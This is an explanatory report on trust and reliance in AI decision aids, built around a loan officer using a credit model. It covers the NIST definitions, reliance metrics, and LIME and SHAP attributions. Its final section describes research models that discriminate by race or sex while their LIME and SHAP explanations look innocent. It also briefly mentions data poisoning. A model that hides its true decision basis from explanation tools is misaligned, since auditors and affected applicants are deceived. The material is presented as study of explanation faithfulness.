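# Trust in AI systems: explainability, interpretability, accountability, and reliance without inspection

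## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and what are the parts of that trust?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when they stand to lose something if it fails. Research on trust began in organisational psychology and in the engineering of cockpits and control rooms. Computer scientists joined in once people began using machine-learning models to inform decisions about credit, bail and medical treatment. Most people who use such a model cannot examine it, so they rely on a statistical account of how it produced an output, knowledge of what it is for and who built it, and records that allow someone to be held responsible for the result. Much of the research examines whether these signals lead people to follow a system when it is right and resist it when it is wrong.

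Suppose a loan officer receives an application for $20,000, and the bank's model returns an 18 per cent risk of default. The bank normally refuses anything above 15 per cent. The officer can see the score and the application form, but she cannot inspect the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) names two kinds of "black box": a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. A credit model that the bank buys from a vendor may well be both. The officer is the model's operator, meaning the person who runs it and acts on its outputs. If the score is too low, she may approve a loan that loses the bank money, and if it is too high, she may refuse a sound applicant.

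### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about people at work, but its definition of trust is now used far beyond that setting. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. Someone with nothing to lose does not need trust. The paper also distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee will trust him with bad news. Two colleagues may cooperate without trust because a powerful manager would punish a betrayal. A loan officer could easily be in a similar position. If the bank penalises staff who override the model, she will follow its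 score whatever she thinks of it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place trust in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this sequence trust is an attitude, and reliance, which means acting on the system's output, is a behaviour. Workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in her own judgment also affect reliance, so an officer with forty files on her desk may accept a score she doubts, and an experienced one may override a model she thinks is generally good.

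Mayer and colleagues define trust as a "willingness," which is closer to an intention than Lee and See's "attitude." Researchers still cite both definitions and, more importantly, both distinguish trust from the act of relying. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much users relied on an AI system without changing how much they trusted it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that a person may have to rely on a system that they do not trust highly. A survey in which loan officers report high trust in a model therefore doesn't show how they use its scores.

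Trustworthiness is a system's actual fitness for a given task, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust and trustworthiness are distinct and that both vary with the task. Mayer and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. A model that its developers fitted to predict defaults on car loans may be quite trustworthy for that task and much less so for predicting whether a first-time bakery owner will default.

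Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine. The argument goes back to Annette Baier, who held that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill rather than on their dependable habits. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this to clinical systems, arguing that they have no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests, so patients can rely on them but cannot trust them as they trust a doctor. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues the same, and rejects a rival proposal that trust is reliance without continuing to check whether the system deserves it. The objection is strong if "trust" has its ordinary meaning, and Mayer and colleagues restricted their own definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. The objection matters less for the practical question, because the loan officer still has an attitude towards the model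 that influences what she does and that researchers can measure. Below, "trust" has Lee and See's weaker sense, which does not assume that the model has goodwill.

Lee and See sort the possible grounds for trust in automation into performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent). They match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues look for in a person. For the loan officer, performance means the model's record on past loans, process means how it weighs income against debt, and purpose means whether its designers intended it for small-business lending. Trust based on several of these grounds tends to survive an unexpected result, but trust based on only one can collapse after a bad week.

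The right amount of trust depends on the system. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of distrust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

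Trust can also be calibrated on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See add *resolution*, how closely trust rises and falls with real differences in capability, and *specificity*, how closely it is tied to particular functions and moments. If the bank's model does well on salaried applicants and badly on the self-employed, an officer who trusts it moderately for everyone will trust it too little for the first group and too much for the second.

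At the level of a single decision there are four possibilities.

| | The model's recommendation is right | The model's recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The officer follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The officer rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers have built several formulas from these four cells, but the table is hard to fill in. An applicant with an 18 per cent risk of default who repays does not prove the score wrong, because most such applicants should repay. If the officer refuses the loan, the bank never learns what would have happened. Even so, the table gives a better target than trust does. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports that researchers have come to treat appropriate reliance as the goal, rather than the greatest possible trust.

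### Explaining a score and interpreting it

The officer cannot look inside the model, but somebody might give her information about the score. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) argues that people routinely confuse two kinds of such information. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation relates the output to what the system is for and to the goals and values of the person using it. His simplest example is a car's "check engine" light, where the explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregular fuel flow and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

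He discusses a case similar to the loan officer's, in which an algorithm recommends rejecting a rental applicant. To explain the result, an analyst would name the type of model (a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability), enter the applicant's data and show that the probability of success falls below the threshold. The analyst might then notice that rental history contributed most. To interpret the same result, an assessor would conclude that the applicant is a risk because he has no rental history, and that he can fix this by building one. The applicant can understand this interpretation without knowing anything about machine learning.

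Broniatowski also describes a loan recommendation system at five levels. The top level is its purpose, recommending loans. Below that are the determination of a credit score, the deep neural network that produces the score, the computation, and finally the workstation and its storage. Each level explains *how* the one above it is carried out and *why* the one below it is there. The loan officer's question of whether to lend belongs at the top level, while a developer looking for a fault works at lower levels.

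This draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people encode information in parallel as exact detail and as a rough "gist", and prefer to decide using the least precise version that still separates their options. An officer who sees "18 per cent" probably acts on the gist, "too risky for us". Broniatowski infers that designing a system to give end users more of either meaning or mechanism may give them less of the other. The theory has a long experimental record with texts, medical decisions and numerical risks, but he had only preliminary data for the claim that explaining and interpreting a model's output are separate processes.

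An explanation lets the officer check whether the model used the right facts. If an income of $60,000 was entered as $6,000, a list of the largest contributions may expose the error. Under Regulation B, a US credit rule that Broniatowski quotes, a lender that refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The officer needs both an explanation and an interpretation, though she is not a developer. Her needs and the credit rule both count against Broniatowski's suggestion that explanations mainly serve developers, while interpretations serve regulators and ordinary users, although he allows that the division is not absolute.

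The explanation doesn't establish whether the mechanism is any good. An account of how a short credit history raised the score can be exact even if short histories have little to do with default among this bank's customers. Broniatowski gives the example of a model that sorts job applicants. If it classifies them by age or race, it fails its purpose of finding merit, even if an engineer can describe its arithmetic precisely.

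An interpretation relates the score to its purpose, which gives the officer something to act on. She learns that the score estimates default on this type of loan, that 18 per cent is above the risk the bank accepts, and that the applicant could improve his position with a year of regular repayments. But she has to trust the process that produced the score, because a clear interpretation doesn't show whether the score is faulty. Broniatowski observes that users such as financial analysts often assume that the programmers implemented the algorithm correctly and that the training data were representative.

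### Accountability, and what else trustworthiness needs

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework for organisations, distinguishes three properties by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST's use of "why" is easy to misread, because a refused applicant who asks "why?" often wants to know which factors counted against him, and in NIST's vocabulary those answer "how".

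Accountability means that an identifiable party can be made to answer for what the system did, on the basis of records. NIST holds that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that "accountability presupposes transparency". That transparency ranges from design decisions and training data to deployment and end users' choices, including who made each decision and when. If the applicant complains six months later, the bank would need to establish which version of the model produced the score, what data went in, what the officer saw, and whether she or a policy made the final decision. Without records of these facts, the vendor can blame the bank's data and the bank can blame the vendor's model, leaving the applicant with nobody to hold to account.

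Accountability helps the officer more indirectly. It gives the vendor and the bank a reason to be careful, and it may protect her if she followed the rules, but it does not help her decide whether this particular figure of 18 per cent is right. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, though it adds that those qualities are hard to establish in an opaque one.

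Explainability, interpretability and accountability are one way of dividing the subject, and they leave out a good deal. The NIST chapter lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for its other characteristics. That order seems right, because if the bank's model predicts default no better than a coin toss, no explanation, statement of purpose or log will make it fit to rely on. Security matters for a related reason, because an attacker who tampers with the training data can spoil a model that performed well when the bank tested it. NIST lists this "data poisoning" among its concerns. The three parts are better understood as ways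 for people who cannot run the tests themselves to judge a system and get redress when it fails.

The list may change, as NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), partly because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes an adaptation with 230 voluntary controls for banks, insurers and their suppliers, which a partnership led by the US Treasury announced in February 2026.

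### The conflict over "interpretability"

Many computer scientists use "interpretable" in a sense that clashes with NIST's. For Rudin, a model is interpretable if its designers have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain. Such models are often short enough to read. She criticises the use of "explanation" to mean a second model built afterwards to imitate a black box. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 inputs. She reports that a three-rule model, which anyone can read in full, predicts about as accurately using only age and past crimes.

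Rudin and NIST use "interpretable" and "explainable" in nearly opposite ways. If the bank replaced its model with a one-page scorecard that added points for income and subtracted them for missed payments, Rudin would call the scorecard interpretable. In NIST's terms, its main strength would be explainability, because the officer could see how it works. She might still not know what the total means for a self-employed baker.

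Researchers have not settled on how to use "explainable" and "interpretable". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls a model interpretable when its prediction mechanism is obvious from its internal structure, but says it will use the two words interchangeably. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed a small sample of 15 practitioners and researchers who specialize in explaining language software, and found no consensus on how to define explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, also finds the terminology inconsistent and attributes the differences more to the intuitions of separate disciplines than to any shared theory.

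"Interpretability" is also used in the term "mechanistic interpretability", which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes as the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks by extracting human-understandable algorithms from their structure. In NIST's scheme, this is a search for explanations.

From here on, this report uses NIST's definitions. *Explainability* is the ability to describe the mechanism, often statistical, that led to an output. *Interpretability* is the ability to say what an output means for its user, given the system's purpose, its setting and how its makers built it. The report refers to the models Rudin prefers as models that people can read directly, and to mechanistic interpretability as the study of model internals.

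## How can we tell whether someone relies on an AI system to the right degree?

To fill in the four cells for a loan officer, a researcher has to know whether the model's recommendation was right and what the officer would have decided without it. A bank seldom knows either for a live application. Experimenters therefore use old cases with known outcomes and ask each participant to answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, 20 of which used this kind of design.

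### Answering twice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. The model classified 86 per cent of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers picked eight reviews that it got right and eight that it got wrong, so that everyone would see plenty of bad advice. They paid a small bonus for each correct decision and did not tell participants how accurate the model was.

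If a participant answers "fake", the model agrees and the participant sticks with "fake", nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. They score the rest with two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
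- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who scored 1 on both measures would take all of the AI's good advice and refuse all of its bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to manage this, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

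Participants who saw the model's answer without any explanation switched to it about equally often whether the advice was good or bad. They abandoned a wrong answer for a right one 30 per cent of the time (an RAIR of 30 per cent) and a right answer for a wrong one 28 per cent of the time (which gives an RSR of 72 per cent). Their accuracy went from 55.5 per cent before the advice to 53.9 per cent after it. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but most of this self-reliance looks like reluctance to change an answer.

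### A hundred loan applications

The ratios don't show how often each kind of case occurs, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the loan officer and the bank's model each decide whether to approve or refuse the same 100 old applications. Both are right in 55 cases, only the model in 25, only the officer in 10, and neither in 10. Alone, the officer would be right in 65 cases and the model in 80.

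The officer then sees the model's recommendations and reconsiders. She switches to the model's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where only the model was right, and keeps her own answer in 4 of the 10 where only she was right.

| | Cases | Officer always follows the model | Officer decides | Officer decides with an extra aid | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
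| Only the model right | 25 | 25 | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct decisions** | **100** | **80** | **79** | **80** | **90** |

Her RAIR is 0.8, her RSR is 0.4 and her score is 79. She would have scored 65 alone and 80 by copying the model's answers without opening a file. Even if she chose the right answer every time she and the model disagreed, she would score only 90, because they make the same mistake in ten cases.

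Suppose the vendor adds an aid, such as a more persuasive display, and the officer switches in 23 of the 25 cases but keeps her own answer in only 2 of the 10. Her score rises to 80, so the vendor can truthfully advertise a gain in accuracy. Her RAIR rises to 0.92, but her RSR falls to 0.2 because she now rejects half as many of the model's errors as before.

If she keeps her decision whenever the model agrees with her, her score is 55 + (25 × RAIR) + (10 × RSR). Raising RAIR by ten percentage points adds 2.5 correct decisions, while raising RSR by the same amount adds only one. Anything that makes her more compliant will tend to raise her score, because the model is usually right when they disagree. A higher score may still lose the bank money. If the two errors she no longer catches are $20,000 loans that nobody repays, and the three extra good decisions each earn $3,000 in interest, the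 bank loses $40,000 to gain $9,000.

These numbers are invented but plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in only about 38 to 40 per cent of cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples produced a higher RAIR and a lower RSR than explanations that highlighted features.

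An older method counts all 100 cases and checks only whether the final decision matched good advice and departed from bad. By that count, the officer accepts 75 of the model's 80 right recommendations (94 per cent) and rejects 4 of its 20 wrong ones (20 per cent). The first figure makes her reliance look better than it is, since she already agreed with the model in 55 of those cases. The second includes ten errors she would have made anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that ten of its 22 studies use this older method and ten use Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. The other two use a "dominance" approach, which also includes the cases of agreement but records whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance across studies therefore has to check which cases each study counted.

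Schemmer and colleagues also propose a threshold for appropriate reliance, which is that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The officer would need at least 81 correct answers to meet it, and she falls short with or without the aid. If she still switched to the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 cases, she would have to keep her own answer in six of the ten.

### Following too often, or following at the wrong times

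The officer's score of 79 is worse than the model's alone, so it seems that she should follow the model more. But she makes eleven errors that perfect selection would avoid, and six of them come from accepting wrong advice, so it also seems that she should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces this contradiction because it mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

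They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability that she takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The officer does so in 26 of 35 disagreements, or 74 per cent. They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, her first answer and the AI's recommendation, and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. The comparison needs four scores:

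1. The *baseline* is the better of always following the AI and always following the person, which here is 80.
2. The *benchmark* is the rational decision-maker's score. It is 90 if the available information is enough to pick the right answer in every disagreement.
3. The *constrained benchmark* is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the officer did. With 26 recommendations to accept, the best choice is all 25 right ones and one wrong one, for a score of 89.
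4. The officer's actual score is 79.

*Reliance loss* is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. It equals the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, divided by the ten points between baseline and benchmark, which gives (90 − 89) / 10 = 0.1. *Discrimination loss* is the performance lost by accepting the wrong recommendations, which is (89 − 79) / 10 = 1.0. Almost all of the officer's loss therefore comes from failing to tell good advice from bad, so telling her to trust the model a little more or a little less would hardly help.

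With the vendor's aid, the officer follows the model in 31 of 35 disagreements. The constrained benchmark falls to 84, so her reliance loss rises to 0.6 and her discrimination loss falls to 0.4. Discrimination loss has to be interpreted alongside the reliance level, because it is zero for someone who always follows the AI and so has no choices left to get wrong. Its fall here doesn't show that the aid taught the officer to spot errors. Before the aid, when she disagreed with the model, she followed 80 per cent of its right recommendations and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. With the aid she follows 92 and 80 per cent, so the difference has shrunk from 20 points to 12.

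The benchmark of 90 also assumes that the officer can tell from the files which disagreements the model got right. If nothing in the files hinted at this, a rational officer would follow the model every time, since it is right in 25 of the 35. The benchmark would then be 80, and accepting the ten wrong recommendations would be the correct policy. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would still count those ten cases as over-reliance. The main difference between the two approaches is whether they grade people by how their decisions turned out or by what they could have known at the time. The second standard is fairer to the officer but harder to apply, because somebody has to estimate what a rational person could have inferred from the file. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used a generous estimate that in effect lets the rational decision-maker know the outcome of each case. They report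 that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, and each time the method changed how the results could be interpreted. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the US law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were, and speculated that explanations had not helped because of over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker gained little from also having the human answer. An experiment like that leaves almost no room for people and AI together to outperform the AI alone.

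In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, some participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested before they saw the AI's prediction, while others saw it together with the question. The reanalysis found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore change how people rely on the AI, and an officer who sees the score as soon as she opens a file may behave differently from the participants in most of these experiments.

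### Why not just ask people whether they trust it?

A questionnaire is much easier to run than an experiment, and 20 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* collected ratings of some kind, such as trust, confidence or usefulness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But their reports accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with the advice, and how often people agree doesn't show whether the advice they accepted was correct.

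*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with a task close to the loan officer's. The researchers gave 306 people ten loan applications, each with eleven facts about the applicant, and asked whether each applicant was creditworthy. They chose the applications so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. Participants answered, saw the AI's prediction (most also saw explanations of it), and answered again. Afterwards they filled in a standard questionnaire on trust in automation.

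People who trusted the AI more were somewhat better at accepting its right advice (trust had a correlation of +0.152 with RAIR) and somewhat worse at resisting its wrong advice (−0.203 with RSR). These tendencies cancelled out, so among the cases where people first disagreed with the AI, the correlation between trust and final accuracy was 0.032, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

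The correlations are small, and the positive one is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold but not at the stricter 0.0125 threshold that He and colleagues also report. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions, so an individual's RSR is based on at most three cases, and the resulting noise could hide a stronger relationship. The questionnaire also came after the task, so agreeing with the AI may have raised people's trust in it, rather than the other way round. Still, these results give a bank no reason to use the questionnaire as a test of good judgment.

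Behaviour can also change without a change in trust. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had influenced the model, RAIR rose from 30 to 39 per cent, but average trust remained at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. A researcher who used only the trust questionnaire would have missed the effect.

### Decisions without an answer key

All of these behavioural measures require somebody to know the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, which leaves no standard for scoring a person who follows it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes a similar difficulty with generative AI. If a chatbot drafts a letter to a refused applicant, the officer may keep two paragraphs, correct a third and delete the rest, and it is hard to say whether she "switched" or "held". Even where the right answer is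 known, Guo and colleagues' framework is limited because it assumes a choice between two answers, and an officer setting an interest rate could settle on a figure between her own and the model's.

The people in these experiments also differ from the operators the results are supposed to describe. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Most studies measured one-off interactions, but a loan officer may work with the same model for years, and her reliance on it in the first week may be a poor predictor of her reliance after a thousand files.

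## How does a statistical explanation of a prediction work, and when is it wrong?

The reasons a vendor gives for a credit score often take the form of a *feature attribution*, a list of facts from the applicant's file ("features"), each with a number for how far it raised or lowered the score. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, can produce this list without access to the model's inner workings. They run the model many times on altered versions of the file and measure how the score changes.

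Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the bank's model uses only two facts and gives these risks of default:

| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 10% | 24% |
| Low income | 18% | 40% |

An applicant with a low income and missed payments gets a prediction of 40 per cent, which is 30 points above the baseline of 10 per cent. Low income alone would add 8 points and missed payments alone would add 14, for a total of 22. The remaining 8 points appear only when both facts are present, and an attribution has to divide them between the two somehow.

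### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It imitates a complicated model with a simple one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single case:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file, for example by switching facts on and off at random.
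2. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original file.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a sum with one coefficient for each of a few features. Errors on the closest copies count most.

The coefficients are the explanation. In the two-fact example there are four possible files. If all four count equally, the fitted sum gives low income 12 points and missed payments 18. If a file's weight halves with each fact that differs from the applicant's, the figures are 13.3 and 19.3. If the file that differs in both facts hardly counts, they approach 16 and 22. The figures differ only because the definition of "close" changed, since the model and the applicant are the same each time.

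Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a simple sum may not be faithful to the model if the model is highly non-linear even near the case. They also noted that the chosen features cannot express some reasons. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of important patches will show that the sepia tone was the reason. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the model and showing the user that figure.

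Even an attribution with imprecise coefficients can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94 per cent of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3 per cent.

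### Shapley values: sharing out the points

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

The loan case has two orders. If income comes first, it raises the risk from 10 to 18 per cent (8 points), and missed payments then raise it from 18 to 40 (22 points). If missed payments come first, they raise it from 10 to 24 (14 points), and income then raises it from 24 to 40 (16 points). Averaging the two orders gives income (8 + 16) / 2 = 12 points and missed payments (22 + 14) / 2 = 18. Adding both to the baseline gives the score, 10 + 12 + 18 = 40.

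For any number of features *n*, the contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only those features are known. The last bracket is the change in that average when *i* is added to S. The fraction before it is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, each fraction is one half.

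Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive attribution with three properties. The contributions and the baseline add up to the score, an absent feature receives zero, and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's contribution doesn't fall. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. With the halving weights above, its fitted sum is 39.1 instead of 40.

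The formula takes a lot of computation because thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model. Most models also can't run when a feature such as income is left blank. A common workaround fills the gap with values from other applicants, as if the features were independent, which can create unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of employment.

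### What the points do not mean

The 12 points show how income affected the model's prediction, not how income affects default. The model may have learned that low earners often have insecure jobs, and a pay rise would not make this applicant's job more secure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) stresses that these explanations concern how a model works, not how the world works. A bank that wants to know whether debt counselling would reduce defaults has to study debt counselling, because attributions can't show its effect.

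The table shows that the applicant's score would fall by 16 points, from 40 to 24, if his income were ordinary. The figure of 12 differs because it is an average that includes an ordering in which he has no missed payments, although he does have some.

The points also depend on the baseline. If the software compares him with low-income applicants who pay on time, the baseline is 18 per cent, his income gets 0 points and his missed payments get 22. Both lists are correct, but an officer who saw only the second would conclude that his income had nothing to do with his score.

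An explanation can name a feature that the model never receives. Rudin argues that this happened with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts that are correlated with race. If so, "because of race" would be a wrong account of the calculation, though the effects could still be unfair. The same error can occur with Shapley values if the software uses correlations between features to fill in missing values. A postcode that the model never uses can then receive credit because it helps to predict income, which the model does use.

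### Counterfactuals, similar cases and confidence scores

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. The applicant's risk would be 18 per cent without the missed payments, or 24 per cent with an ordinary income. Both are above the bank's limit of 15 per cent, so neither change alone would be enough. Making both changes would lower his risk to 10 per cent and reverse the decision. The Shapley values rank missed payments first, which might have led him to think that clearing his record would be enough.

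Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, note that methods for generating counterfactuals often try to change as few features as possible, and that the results often suggest nothing a person can act on. For example, nobody can go back and make a missed payment on time. Rudin adds that the smallest change may differ from person to person. Paying off $1,000 of debt is easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the bank may have no data on that difference.

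*Example-based explanations* show similar past cases, such as the ten previous applicants most like the current one, four of whom defaulted. The officer can compare them with what she knows about the current applicant. Someone has to decide what counts as similar, and unless the model works by comparing cases, the ten applicants may not have affected the score.

A *confidence score* estimates how likely an answer is to be right or an event to happen, without giving reasons. It is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the scores imply. If 200 applicants each receive a score of 18 per cent, about 36 of them should default. If 60 default, the real rate is 30 per cent and the model is understating the risk.

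A well-calibrated score can still be uninformative. If one applicant in ten defaults, a model that gives everybody a 10 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A model can also rank people well and be badly calibrated. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports an example using data from 442,067 people in a US health survey. The researchers trained ten kinds of model to identify respondents who had had a heart attack. Given one person who had had a heart attack and one who hadn't, every model ranked the pair correctly about 84 per cent of the time. But the conventional models' risk estimates were wrong by 23 to 29 percentage points on average, because the training procedure had given extra weight to the rare heart attack cases. A standard correction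 cut the error to half a point or less for every model, so the fault is easy to repair once someone checks for it.

Good average results can hide poor ones for particular groups. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tried conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90 per cent. The method met this target overall but reached only 82 per cent for people aged 60 and over, who were at the highest risk. For 59 per cent of this older group, the set included both possible answers, and when it included only one, that answer was wrong 44 per cent of the time. Calibrating separately for each group restored the 90 per cent rate but left both answers in the set for 71 per cent of the older group.

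### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A *faithful* explanation correctly reports what drove the output, whether or not it persuades anyone. Usually nobody has an independent record of this, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Most of the well-known tests date from 2018 to 2022.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a neural network. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise. If a map looks the same after either change, it can't be describing what the original network learned.

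Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the parameters were randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Some other methods gave mixed results. After much of the network had been randomised, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A map that traces this outline looks convincing because the bird is in the photograph, but Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, draws very similar pictures.

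*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that whether a method passes depends on the task. In its experiments, guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that fails on one kind of image may therefore be usable on another. A pass is also weak evidence, since it shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

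A vendor might also want the explanation to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models to decide real cases entirely by race or sex while their LIME and SHAP explanations looked innocent. They used data on defendants, on crime in US communities and on 1,000 German loan applicants. The loan models were built to decide by sex alone, yet LIME ranked a harmless feature (the loan rate as a share of income) first for 91 per cent of applicants, and SHAP did so for 85 per cent. SHAP was harder to fool. The models built to fool LIME followed the discriminatory rule in every case, but those built to fool SHAP departed from it in 9 to 25 per cent of cases.

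Both methods have this weakness because they test the model on altered files, and its behaviour on those need not match its behaviour on real ones. A list of attributions that shows no sign of bias is therefore poor evidence that a lender doesn't discriminate, especially if the lender or its vendor produced the list. Comparing the model's decisions on real applicants of each sex would be a better test.

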